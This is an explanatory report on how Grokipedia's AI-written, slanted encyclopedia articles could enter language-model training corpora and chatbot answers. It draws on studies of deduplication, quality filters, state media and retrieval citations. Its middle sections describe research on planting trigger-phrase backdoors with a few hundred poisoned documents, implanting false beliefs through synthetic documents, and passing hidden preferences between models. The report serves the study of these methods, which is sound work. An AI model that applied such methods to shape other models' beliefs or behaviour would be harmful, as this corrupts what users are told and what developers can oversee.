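Deduplication would probably remove Grokipedia articles copied from Wikipedia and keep the rewritten ones. Articles without the Wikipedia notice averaged 0.77 on Triedman and Mantzarlis's similarity scale, compared with 0.90 for those with it. Those scores measure similarity in meaning rather than exact wording, so they are only a rough guide to what a deduplication program would remove. If it removed mainly the copies, the remaining articles would be more slanted on average than Grokipedia as a whole.

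If Grok copied a Wikipedia article and changed only a few phrases, a deduplication program would still treat the two versions as duplicates, and might keep Grokipedia's and delete Wikipedia's. The slanted phrases would then replace the original wording. Developers who also add Wikipedia as a separate source, as many do, would still have the original.

Revision can also increase the number of copies. Grok rewrote many articles in March 2026, so crawls from before and after the rewrite could hold two versions of DeWine's biography. If the wording changed enough, both would survive deduplication, and a model would train on both versions.

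### Quality classifiers

The remaining pages vary greatly in quality, so many developers score them with a quality classifier, usually a small model trained to tell a set of good examples from ordinary web pages. Wikipedia is a common source of good examples. For LLaMA, Meta instead trained a classifier to recognize pages like those Wikipedia cites, and discarded the rest. EleutherAI's good examples for Pile-CC were pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times.

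OpenAI's method for GPT-3 shows how much a score can matter. Its good examples included Wikipedia, books and pages shared on Reddit. Each crawled page received a score s between 0 and 1, and a random draw then decided whether to keep it:

probability of keeping a page = (2 − s)^−9

Pages that looked more like the good examples scored higher and were more likely to enter the corpus. A page with a score of 0.9 had a 42% chance, about 16 times the 2.6% chance of a page with a score of 0.5.

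These classifiers learned which words and styles are typical of the good examples, but none of their training examples were labelled for political slant. DeWine's biography has the headings, dates and impersonal tone of a Wikipedia article, so it would probably score well, and quite possibly higher than a fair but clumsy blog post about him. Baack quotes the researcher Leo Gao's warning that heavy filtering can favour pages with "features superficially resembling the high quality data".

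Filters can also favour text that nobody meant to promote. In *Gaperon*, a study that used Common Crawl data, Nathan Godey and colleagues found that neural quality filters amplify benchmark contamination, meaning that the filtered text contained relatively more material from the tests developers use to compare models. This may be because test questions resemble educational writing. If so, the filters could also favour machine-written encyclopedia articles.

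A classifier might instead score slanted articles slightly lower. Wikipedia's editors try to avoid loaded language, so a page full of it would look less like Wikipedia. The examples of good text used to train the classifier may also be slanted. Reddit's users are mostly male and white, and a classifier trained on their choices could give higher scores to text that uses the vocabulary they prefer. Researchers could measure these effects by running a public classifier on matching Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles, then on two versions of the same paragraph that differ only in a few loaded words. Adding one phrase to a long biography would probably barely change its score.

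A page with a good score can still be left out, because developers can move the cutoff to get the amount of text they want, as EleutherAI did for Pile-CC. The same biography could therefore be included in one corpus and excluded from another.

### How much of the web AI writes

Grokipedia is a small part of the machine-written text that these filters have to handle. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They ran a detector called Pangram on the longest paragraph of each English page. By mid-2025, Pangram classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

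Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* also found signs of AI authorship in 35% of a different sample, the English pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl that had a publication date after ChatGPT's launch. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in a crawl have such a date, and they may not be typical of the rest.

A crawl also contains many older pages, so its overall share of pages with AI text is lower. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives and corrected for errors in AI detection. They estimate that in August 2026, 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of main text contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 8.1 percentage points a year from January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

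These averages combine very different rates. AI text appeared on 32.8% of English-only pages but on 17.0% of pages with no English, so a filter that keeps only English would raise the proportion of pages with AI text. That proportion was 11.6% on the web's most central domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least central ones, mostly small businesses, local groups and personal sites. It was about 6% on .edu and .gov domains and 29.5% on .com.

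These percentages count whole pages, including pages that AI only edited, so none of them is the synthetic share α. Developers also combine recent crawls with older ones. A corpus drawn equally from a 2021 crawl and the August 2026 crawl would have AI text on roughly 12% of its pages before filtering, and quality filters could raise or lower that figure.

The studies also didn't measure political slant. The closest result is from Dolezal and colleagues, who found that AI-written sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites. The same study found no significant link between the growth of AI text and factual errors. If models from different companies share a political slant, many similar pages could repeat it far more widely than one encyclopedia does.

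Common Crawl also collects text that governments control. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, searched it for 326 domains that follow Chinese censorship rules, including government sites and state media, and found text from 325. That count doesn't show how much text each site contributed or how much of it survived later filtering.

### A small share of the corpus, a large share of a topic

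After filtering, developers choose how often to train the model on each source. The following estimate shows what this could mean for Grokipedia. It assumes six million articles, 1.3 tokens per word and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. It also assumes that every article gets into the corpus, which is unlikely.

No average article length is available for the whole site, so the estimate uses three values. Vlahos and colleagues found an average of 6,500 words for politicians' biographies in version 0.2. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) reports 11,785 words for a sample that includes some very long articles. The third value, 1,000 words, is an assumption, in case most articles on obscure subjects are short.

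| Average article length | Total tokens | Share of corpus, read once | Share of corpus, read three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words | 8 billion | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 6,500 words | 51 billion | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 11,785 words | 92 billion | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Grokipedia stays below 2% of the corpus in every case. To give it triple weight, a developer would also have to treat it as a special source, as OpenAI and Meta did with Wikipedia.

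The share on a particular topic can be very different. If an encyclopedia has g words about a subject, the rest of the corpus has h words about it, and the model reads the encyclopedia w times as often as the other text, then:

topical share = w × g ÷ (w × g + h)

Suppose Grokipedia has a 6,500-word biography of a county official, and 20 other web pages each have 500 words about her. The biography would supply 39% of the text about her, or 66% if training used it three times as often as the other pages. The rest of the corpus might have 20 million words about a governor like DeWine. A biography of the same length would then supply 0.03% of the text about him, or 0.1% with triple weight. These word counts are invented, but real corpora show a similar contrast. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* matched 1.64% of all Chinese-language documents in the web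 corpus CulturaX to state-coordinated media, but a far higher share of those that named political leaders or institutions.

Grokipedia articles may seldom make up a large share of the text on a topic and also be strongly slanted. They differ most from Wikipedia on controversial subjects, which people write about constantly, while the average shift across all the biographies that Koch and Posztos matched was close to zero. A large share and a strong slant are most likely to occur together in biographies of state legislators and local candidates, who have clear political positions but little other coverage.

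## What a model learns from slanted text in one round of training

Pretraining pushes a model's predictions towards the patterns in its training text. Suppose a fraction p of the passages that introduce a politician call her "pro-life" and the rest call her "anti-abortion". If the model gives "pro-life" a probability of q, its average loss (the error that training reduces) is:

loss = −p × log(q) − (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

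The loss is lowest when q = p, so a perfectly trained model would use each phrase as often as the text did. If an encyclopedia supplies a share t of the text about her and uses "pro-life" at a rate a, while other pages use it at a rate b, then:

p = t × a + (1 − t) × b

Suppose the encyclopedia uses the phrase 80% of the time and other pages use it 30% of the time. For the invented county official, whose Grokipedia biography supplied 39% of the text about her, the model's probability p of using the phrase would rise from 30% to about 50%. For a governor whose biography supplied only 0.03% of the text, p would hardly change.

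Real models generalize, so the wording of thousands of conservatives' biographies could affect how a model describes a politician it has read little about. They also use context, so a model could learn that encyclopedias prefer one phrase and blogs another. Only experiments can show how much these effects matter, and the best so far used Chinese state media, which was written by people rather than AI.

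### State media in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six studies that follow state media text from web crawls to chatbot answers. After removing duplicates, they had 423,134 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to government scripts and 198,693 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared these with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, which comes from Common Crawl. They counted two documents as a match if their five-word sequences had a similarity of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Research assistants checked a sample and judged that, in at least 85.6% of the pairs just above this cutoff, one document had copied the other or both had copied a shared source.

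The overall match rate of 1.64% amounts to about 3.1 million documents. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. For documents about soccer and the weather, it was close to the overall rate. These percentages count whole documents, but most matching documents shared only some passages with state media.

Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government or news website. The ten domains with the most matches included those of a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Official phrases had spread so widely that a developer who removed every known government and news domain would still keep most of this text. Blocking Grokipedia's domain would likewise miss any copies of its articles that people had pasted elsewhere.

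The matched documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia's domain by about 41 to 1, but that ratio includes copies of state media from anywhere on the web and Wikipedia text only from Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

The researchers could not inspect the training data of commercial models, so they tested what the models had memorized. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This suggests the models had probably trained on state media, but a model can reproduce a slogan without its other answers becoming more favourable to the government.

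### Training a model on state media

To measure the effect on answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions:

- One trained on news that the government had scripted.
- One trained on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, which they matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length.
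- One trained on ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length, without state media matches.

Each version then received the same short post-training, mostly in English. The researchers asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about Chinese politics, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training.

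After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model's answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Each example held at most 512 tokens, so the training used at most 3.3 million tokens, compared with 2 trillion in Llama 2's original pretraining.

The other two corpora also made the answers more favourable, but less so, so some of the shift came from training on Chinese text of any kind. The gap between scripted and unscripted news is better evidence of slant, since both came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar subjects. This gap probably understates the total effect of state control, because the unscripted articles were also state-controlled.

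When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the version trained on web pages answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news described China as a hybrid system, and the version trained on scripted news called it a democracy.

The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. Training on state media last exaggerates the effect, because the most recent text tends to influence a model most. In ordinary pretraining, state media would be mixed with other text throughout the run. Waight and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect is not peculiar to one model, but they also trained that model on state media last.

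The effect of the scripted news varied greatly by language and was strongest for answers in simplified Chinese, the script of the articles. It carried over to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese, and less to Korean. English answers also shifted, but not as much. Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China, so the model had not just become more flattering about governments in general.

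### Asking commercial models in two languages

Outsiders can compare a commercial model's answers in different languages, though they can't retrain it without state media. If Chinese state media has influenced a model, the model should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each had come from. They chose the Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions. Questions from real users produced a similar pattern in several models, and the larger model from each company showed a wider gap. With GPT-4o and Claude Opus as judges, the Chinese answer was rated more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus.

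Waight and colleagues tested whether a gap like this could arise because people write more warmly about their own country, whoever controls the press. They studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' governments, institutions and leaders, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in the national language tended to favour the government compared with those in English. Where the press was freest, the answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. National pride alone would not explain this difference between countries.

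The pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages. But it is still a correlation across 37 countries, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. The correlation also doesn't distinguish the effect of propaganda, which adds favourable text, from that of censorship, which removes criticism.

Together, the studies make a strong case that state media affects commercial models. They do not show how large the effect is, because nobody has trained the same commercial model with and without state media.

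*Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, repeats the 37-country test on seven newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports that GPT-5.5 shows the same relationship with press freedom. However, the test can miss a slant that a model shows in both languages. *Cross-Model Audit*, another page on the site, reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro favours China in both, so the gap between its answers is small even though its lean is not small. A slant from an English-language encyclopedia could be just as hard to detect this way if it carried over into other languages.

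The fact that people wrote these articles probably makes little difference to pretraining, since the model predicts the next token in the same way whoever wrote the text. Other differences from Grokipedia matter more. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other training text and is used mainly in one country. Grokipedia contains a lot of text, and a single model's writing may well be consistent. But it covers American politics in English, the language with the most other training text.

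### Evidence from encyclopedias and partisan text

The closest precedent for a slanted encyclopedia affecting a model predates chatbots. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared Chinese Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, a much larger encyclopedia that people write and Baidu reviews before publication. On sensitive subjects, Baidu allows only government media as sources.

They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. One set came from each encyclopedia, and the method was the same for both. For each political term, they calculated:

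score = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words

One test used positive words about stability and prosperity and negative words about chaos and decline. Terms for democracy (effect size −0.50), freedom (−0.62) and collective action such as protests (−0.66) scored lower in Baidu's embeddings than in Wikipedia's, while terms for the Communist Party scored higher (1.05). By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

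Some results depended on the word list. With a general list of positive and negative words, the difference for democracy remained (−0.56), but the difference for freedom nearly disappeared (0.06). Dissidents scored lower in Baidu's embeddings with one list and higher with the other. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike has too little text about dissidents to create strong associations. If so, leaving people out of an encyclopedia may give a model weak associations with them rather than negative ones.

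Yang and Roberts also tested the embeddings on a practical task. They trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, changing only the embeddings. The programs using Baidu's embeddings rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively than those using Wikipedia's. One labelled "Tsai Ing-wen: Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does" as negative. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this slant, because the most accurate type of program scored 82.84% with Baidu's embeddings and 81.60% with Wikipedia's. The difference in ratings for freedom was 0.13 with the simplest type of program and 0.04 with the most accurate, so a better program may rely less on the slant in its embeddings.

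Yang and Roberts could not separate censorship from other differences between the encyclopedias, such as who edits them. This makes the effect of censorship hard to measure, but it matters less for showing that a model can absorb an encyclopedia's slant. A bigger limitation is that each set of embeddings was trained on a single encyclopedia, whereas a modern language model could train on both, along with billions of other pages.

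In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news and Reddit posts, then gave the models a political questionnaire. The models generally moved towards the politics of the new text, but most of the shifts were small. The training also affected how well the models detected hate speech against different groups and misinformation from different sources. Both models were tiny by today's standards, so the size of the shifts is a poor guide to how far current models would move.

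More recently, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training corpora of three open models and used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Corpus | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
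| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preferred answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

By this classification, the training corpora already lean left. Adding a right-leaning encyclopedia could make a model more balanced on average but more slanted on some subjects.

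Ceron and colleagues also compared the corpora with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. They scored a corpus's stance on each issue as:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each. The average correlation between corpus and model was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Stances on "law and order" were among the weakest in most of the corpora and most of the models.

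This is weaker evidence than it looks that models learn their politics from their training data, because it covers only eight issues and the corpora had very similar stances. The average correlation between one pretraining corpus and another was 0.96, so a model's opinions would probably correlate well even with a corpus it had never seen. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative rather than causal. A better test would use corpora whose stances differ more.

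### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a small, fixed number of documents can plant a hidden behaviour in a model. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 of these documents, but not when it included 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

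The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not dilute the effect. The formula at the start of this section may explain why. The trigger appeared only in the planted documents, so they supplied all the text about what should follow it, and t was 1 however large the corpus became. By contrast, the word "abortion" appears on a vast number of other pages, so 250 more would barely change t.

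A political lean also has to appear in answers to ordinary questions, whereas the gibberish appeared only after the trigger. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents, so their result does not show that 250 articles could change a model's answers about abortion. That would take far more text, although *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone could spread it widely through public comment sections.

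The result is more relevant to obscure people. A county official's name might appear on so few pages that it works somewhat like a trigger. But Grokipedia has only one article about her, and even several versions from different crawls would be far fewer than 100 documents. Repetition helps a model memorize text, so a single biography may have little effect. Grokipedia is more likely to influence a model through a consistent style across thousands of biographies, which the model could apply to people who rarely appear in its training data.

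The effect of slanted text also depends on when the model sees it. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. The behaviour gradually weakened as they continued training on clean text. A slanted encyclopedia would probably have more influence near the end of pretraining, when the developers of Olmo 3 and Nvidia's models give more weight to high-quality sources.

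### Whether models learn more from text that looks reliable

The formula treats every page equally, but a model may learn more from some kinds of pages than others. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They trained a model on statements linking made-up names to famous people, each marked with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and statements with the other did not. When the model then trained on new statements with the same tags, it learned more from those with the reliable tag, although nothing in its training explained the tags.

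An encyclopedia's style might work like the reliable tag. If text with Wikipedia's headings and tone usually agrees with the rest of the corpus, a model could learn to give such text more weight, including Grokipedia's articles, which resemble Wikipedia's. But if Grokipedia often conflicts with other pages and has a recognizable style of its own, a model could learn to discount it. The experiment used artificial tags and simple facts, so it is only weak evidence for either possibility.

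Synthetic document finetuning is closer to training on an AI-written encyclopedia. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a large and varied set of documents that all treated a false claim as true. They then trained another model on the documents and tested whether it acted as if it believed the claim. To check for more than repetition, researchers can ask questions that depend on the claim indirectly, argue against the claim, and examine the model's internal activity for signs that it represents the claim as true.

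Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) applied stricter tests in *Believe It or Not*. The model maintained many of the implanted claims when challenged, and they affected its reasoning on related questions. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. These experiments show that text written by one model can change what another treats as fact. However, the training used many documents that all agreed on a single claim, and it took place after ordinary pretraining. An encyclopedia usually has one article on a subject, and other sources in the training data may disagree with it.

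These experiments also tested facts, and no experiment seems to have tested framing in the same way. The persona articles in *LLMpedia* would suit such a test. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the conservative articles about the civil rights movement and another on the left-leaning ones, then ask both about that movement and a different one. If their answers differed only on the civil rights movement, the models would have learned particular descriptions, whereas differences on both movements would mean they had learned a more general lean.

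### Transmission without slanted words

A model can also pass on a preference through unrelated text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained a second copy of the same model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

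The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models, meaning that they came from different pretraining runs. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why the shared starting point matters. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the first model its preference, and let J be a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The first model's outputs then differ from the original's by roughly JΔ. If the copy takes one small training step to imitate those outputs, with squared error as the loss, its own parameters change by:

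Δ′ = k × JᵀJΔ

where k is a small positive number and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the two changes is:

Δ · Δ′ = k × |JΔ|²

Because a square cannot be negative, the copy never moves away from the first model's preference and usually moves towards it, whatever the text is about. The guarantee no longer holds for a model with a different starting point, because its J is different.

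Grokipedia is therefore unlikely to pass a hidden lean to another company's model in this way. It could affect later versions of Grok if they share a base model with the version that wrote the articles, and removing loaded words from the articles would not prevent this. The effect might still be small, because the copy in the owl experiment trained only on the other model's output, while pretraining would mix Grokipedia with much other text.

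### How far post-training covers a lean

In the Llama 2 experiment, the effect of state media was still easy to detect after post-training on about 6,700 general instructions, most of them in English. When Waight and colleagues translated the same instructions into Chinese, the effect became smaller. Nobody had designed the instructions to correct political slant, so even ordinary post-training can weaken it, at least when the instructions are in the same language as the questions.

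Researchers can study the whole training process of Olmo 3 because its developers released the data and several stages of the model. Ceron and colleagues found that it leaned the same way politically before and after post-training, though the comparison is rough because a model without post-training often fails to answer political questions clearly. On average, 2.46% of the post-training documents were political, compared with 5.4% in the pretraining corpora, but the political documents used in post-training leaned further left. Post-training of this kind would probably reinforce a left-leaning slant from pretraining and counteract a right-leaning one.

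Testing with opinion questions may also make post-training look more effective than it is. Developers can train a chatbot to give balanced answers about abortion, but they are less likely to have trained it on how to introduce a state legislator. A lean could therefore remain in the biographies the chatbot writes after disappearing from its stated opinions. The evidence on whether planted triggers survive post-training is also unsettled. Souly and colleagues cite one study in which gibberish triggers survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and another in which hidden behaviours survived more often in larger models, although the researchers had planted those behaviours after pretraining.

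## How AI answers and new pages repeat a slanted source

A model learns from a web crawl only when a developer trains it on that data, which can take months. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a new page as soon as a search engine lists it. The page's text goes into the model's input, so a slanted page can affect an answer even if the model learned nothing about the subject in training.

### From a search result back into a crawl

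Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a county official whose longest biography is on Grokipedia. The chatbot sends a query to a search engine, gets back a ranked list of pages, and copies passages from a few of them into the model's input. The model writes a short answer, usually with links. The user pastes the answer into a blog post, a crawler copies the post, and a developer later trains a new model on it.

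The record of the text's origin can be lost at several points. The chatbot may not name Grokipedia as a source, or the user may copy the words without the links. Even if the user keeps the links, the developer may remove them when preparing the text for training, as Meta did with Wikipedia's hyperlinks for LLaMA. The new model then receives a paragraph about the official from a website with no apparent connection to Grokipedia.

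Most of the barriers that could keep Grokipedia's own pages out of training data would not keep this paragraph out. Grokipedia's robots.txt file doesn't apply to the blog, and a deduplication program would probably not match a paraphrase to the original. The blog post is also another page about the official, so it looks like independent confirmation of Grokipedia's account.

Klonick, DiResta and Patja (2026), in *Grokipedia's Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta*, describe a case in which Grok appeared to confirm a finding but may only have repeated it. The day after DiResta and Robertson reported that Grokipedia had stopped changing, DiResta saw Grok tell X users that no edits had gone through since April. She wondered whether Grok was simply repeating her article, and Klonick was sure it had drawn on the article or on press coverage of it. Yet DiResta also said that Grok "did actually confirm"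 the finding. The finding was well supported anyway, but a false claim could gain a second apparent source in the same way.

Nobody seems to have measured how much slant survives these steps. A 200-word answer must leave out most of a 6,500-word biography, and a chatbot trained to give balanced answers might replace "pro-life" with "anti-abortion". A slanted choice of facts is harder to correct. If the biography omits a scandal, the answer will probably omit it too, unless another search result includes it or the model learned it in training.

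### How often chatbots cite Grokipedia

Ahrefs, a company that sells data on web searches, keeps a database of millions of prompts and AI systems' answers to them. In March 2026, *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) reported that the database contained 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24,914,778 of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many. By Ahrefs's estimate, Wikipedia also got 1,615 times as many page views from search engines. Relative to that traffic, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia.

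AI answers cited Grokipedia 0.48 times per page, compared with 6.69 times for Wikipedia. The true rate for Grokipedia may have been even lower, because Ahrefs had found only 737,930 of its pages, while its site map listed 5.9 million in August.

These counts depend on which prompts are in the database, and they don't show how many people saw the answers. They also leave out answers that used Grokipedia without citing it. Most importantly for slant, a citation may support only an uncontroversial fact, such as a date of birth.

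ChatGPT accounted for most of the citations in earlier Ahrefs figures, which The Verge published in January. Grokipedia appeared in about 263,000 answers from ChatGPT, 8,600 from Google's Gemini, 7,700 from Microsoft's Copilot and two from Perplexity. It appeared in only 567 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. Law says this is because AI Overviews rely heavily on pages that rank well in search. Grokipedia's average position was about 41st for the searches in which it appeared, while Wikipedia's was about 12th.

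In January 2026, the Guardian tested GPT-5.2, a model used in ChatGPT. According to Dataconomy, the model cited Grokipedia nine times in answering more than a dozen questions. It cited Grokipedia on more obscure subjects, but not on the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 or the HIV/AIDS epidemic, where the press had widely reported Grokipedia's errors. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* mentions the Iranian government's links to the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell, and Richard Evans, a British historian who was an expert witness in a libel case about Holocaust denial. On Evans, ChatGPT repeated claims that the Guardian had already debunked.

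heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia's content also appeared in answers from Anthropic's Claude. It adds that ChatGPT sometimes failed to list Grokipedia as a source for material that seemed clearly to come from it. In those cases the record of the source was lost before any user had copied the answer. The tests were too small to show how often this happens, and journalists had picked the questions.

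Jim Yu, who runs the analytics firm BrightEdge, told The Verge that AI systems mostly use Grokipedia for "non-sensitive queries" such as definitions. If so, most citations pass on little political slant, since Grokipedia differs most from Wikipedia on contested subjects. Retrieval probably poses the greatest risk on questions that are both obscure and politically sensitive, like those about Evans and MTN-Irancell, because a search may find few other pages to balance Grokipedia's.

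A change in search rankings can quickly reduce this risk. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026) reports that Grokipedia rose sharply in Google's results until January and then dropped within weeks. Malte Landwehr of Peec AI, which tracks chatbot answers, found that ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode began recommending it less often at about the same time. The timing suggests that even ChatGPT, which Google does not run, depends on similar search results or similar signals of quality. A lower ranking would not remove a slant that a model had already learned from Grokipedia in training.

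Grokipedia still had readers after the fall. DiResta and Robertson cite an estimate of 6.7 million visits in June 2026. By then its articles had been frozen for weeks, so chatbots that retrieved them could pass on outdated or uncorrected text.

More recent figures suggest that Grokipedia has strong competition for ChatGPT's citations. Reddit and Wikipedia rank highest in *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2025), which Ahrefs keeps up to date. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* that government health sites, research sites and regulators rose in ChatGPT's US rankings while explainer sites fell. He also reports that most free answers to logged-out users involved no search. A slanted page could affect those answers only by the slower route of entering the model's training data.

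### Grokipedia's citations of Grok

Grokipedia repeats AI answers. *What did Elon change?* found that it cited Grok's account on X 232 times, in addition to the 1,050 links to shared Grok conversations it had at launch. Wikipedia did not cite the account. People on X often ask the account whether a post is true, and DiResta says many of them trust it more than professional fact-checkers. The account's public replies can then become sources for Grokipedia, which Grok writes.

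Triedman and Mantzarlis call this "LLM auto-citogenesis". The term comes from "citogenesis", a word coined in the web comic xkcd for what happens when someone adds an unsourced claim to Wikipedia, a journalist repeats it, and Wikipedia then cites the journalist. With Grok, one model can write both the source and the article that cites it.

When a claim is repeated, its caveats can be lost along with its source. Grok ended the conversation about Guy Verhofstadt by describing some of its "dirt" as solid and some as speculative, but Grokipedia's article presented the claim it took from that conversation as fact. That claim is fairly mild, but a rumour could be presented as fact in the same way.

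Visible self-citation is rare. Triedman and Mantzarlis's figures imply that Grokipedia had over 40 million citations at launch, so the two kinds of link to Grok made up about 3 in every 100,000. This count would miss pages that had copied Grok's answers without saying so. Grokipedia's references also don't reliably show where its text came from. They linked to Wikipedia and its sister sites only 445 times, although xAI had adapted more than half of the articles from Wikipedia.

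### Musk's plan to retrain Grok on rewritten knowledge

Musk proposed a more direct loop four months before Grokipedia opened. In a post on 21 June 2025, reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that xAI would use its next version of Grok "to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and "then retrain on that", because models trained on uncorrected data contained too much "garbage". The Decoder reports that he also asked X users to supply training material in the form of "divisive facts", which he described as politically incorrect but true.

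He explained the method on the All-In podcast in September, according to Fortune (2025). Telecomlive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* quotes him as saying that Grok takes a page, works out what is true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrites it. He used Wikipedia as his example but said the same applied to books and other websites. David Sacks, one of the podcast's hosts and then a White House adviser on AI, suggested publishing the knowledge base as "Grokipedia". The encyclopedia therefore seems to have begun as a way to publish text meant for training.

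A Grokipedia article on the public web has to get past crawling rules and other companies' filters before it can influence a new model. Under Musk's plan, xAI would control the model that writes the text, the text and the model that learns from it, so it could make the synthetic share of the training data as large as it liked. If the new model had the same base model as the one that wrote the text, it might also pick up preferences that no reader could find in the text, as in the owl experiment.

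Other developers also train on rewritten web pages, and rewriting does not necessarily increase slant. A model that checked a biased page against good evidence could make it fairer. But deciding what context is "missing" is often a political judgement, and a single model would probably make similar judgements across millions of pages, whereas the biases of many human authors partly cancel out.

It is unclear whether xAI carried out the plan. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* (December 2025) found that the company had disclosed nothing about how it acquires training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the company's lawsuit against that law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and would violate its right to free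 speech.

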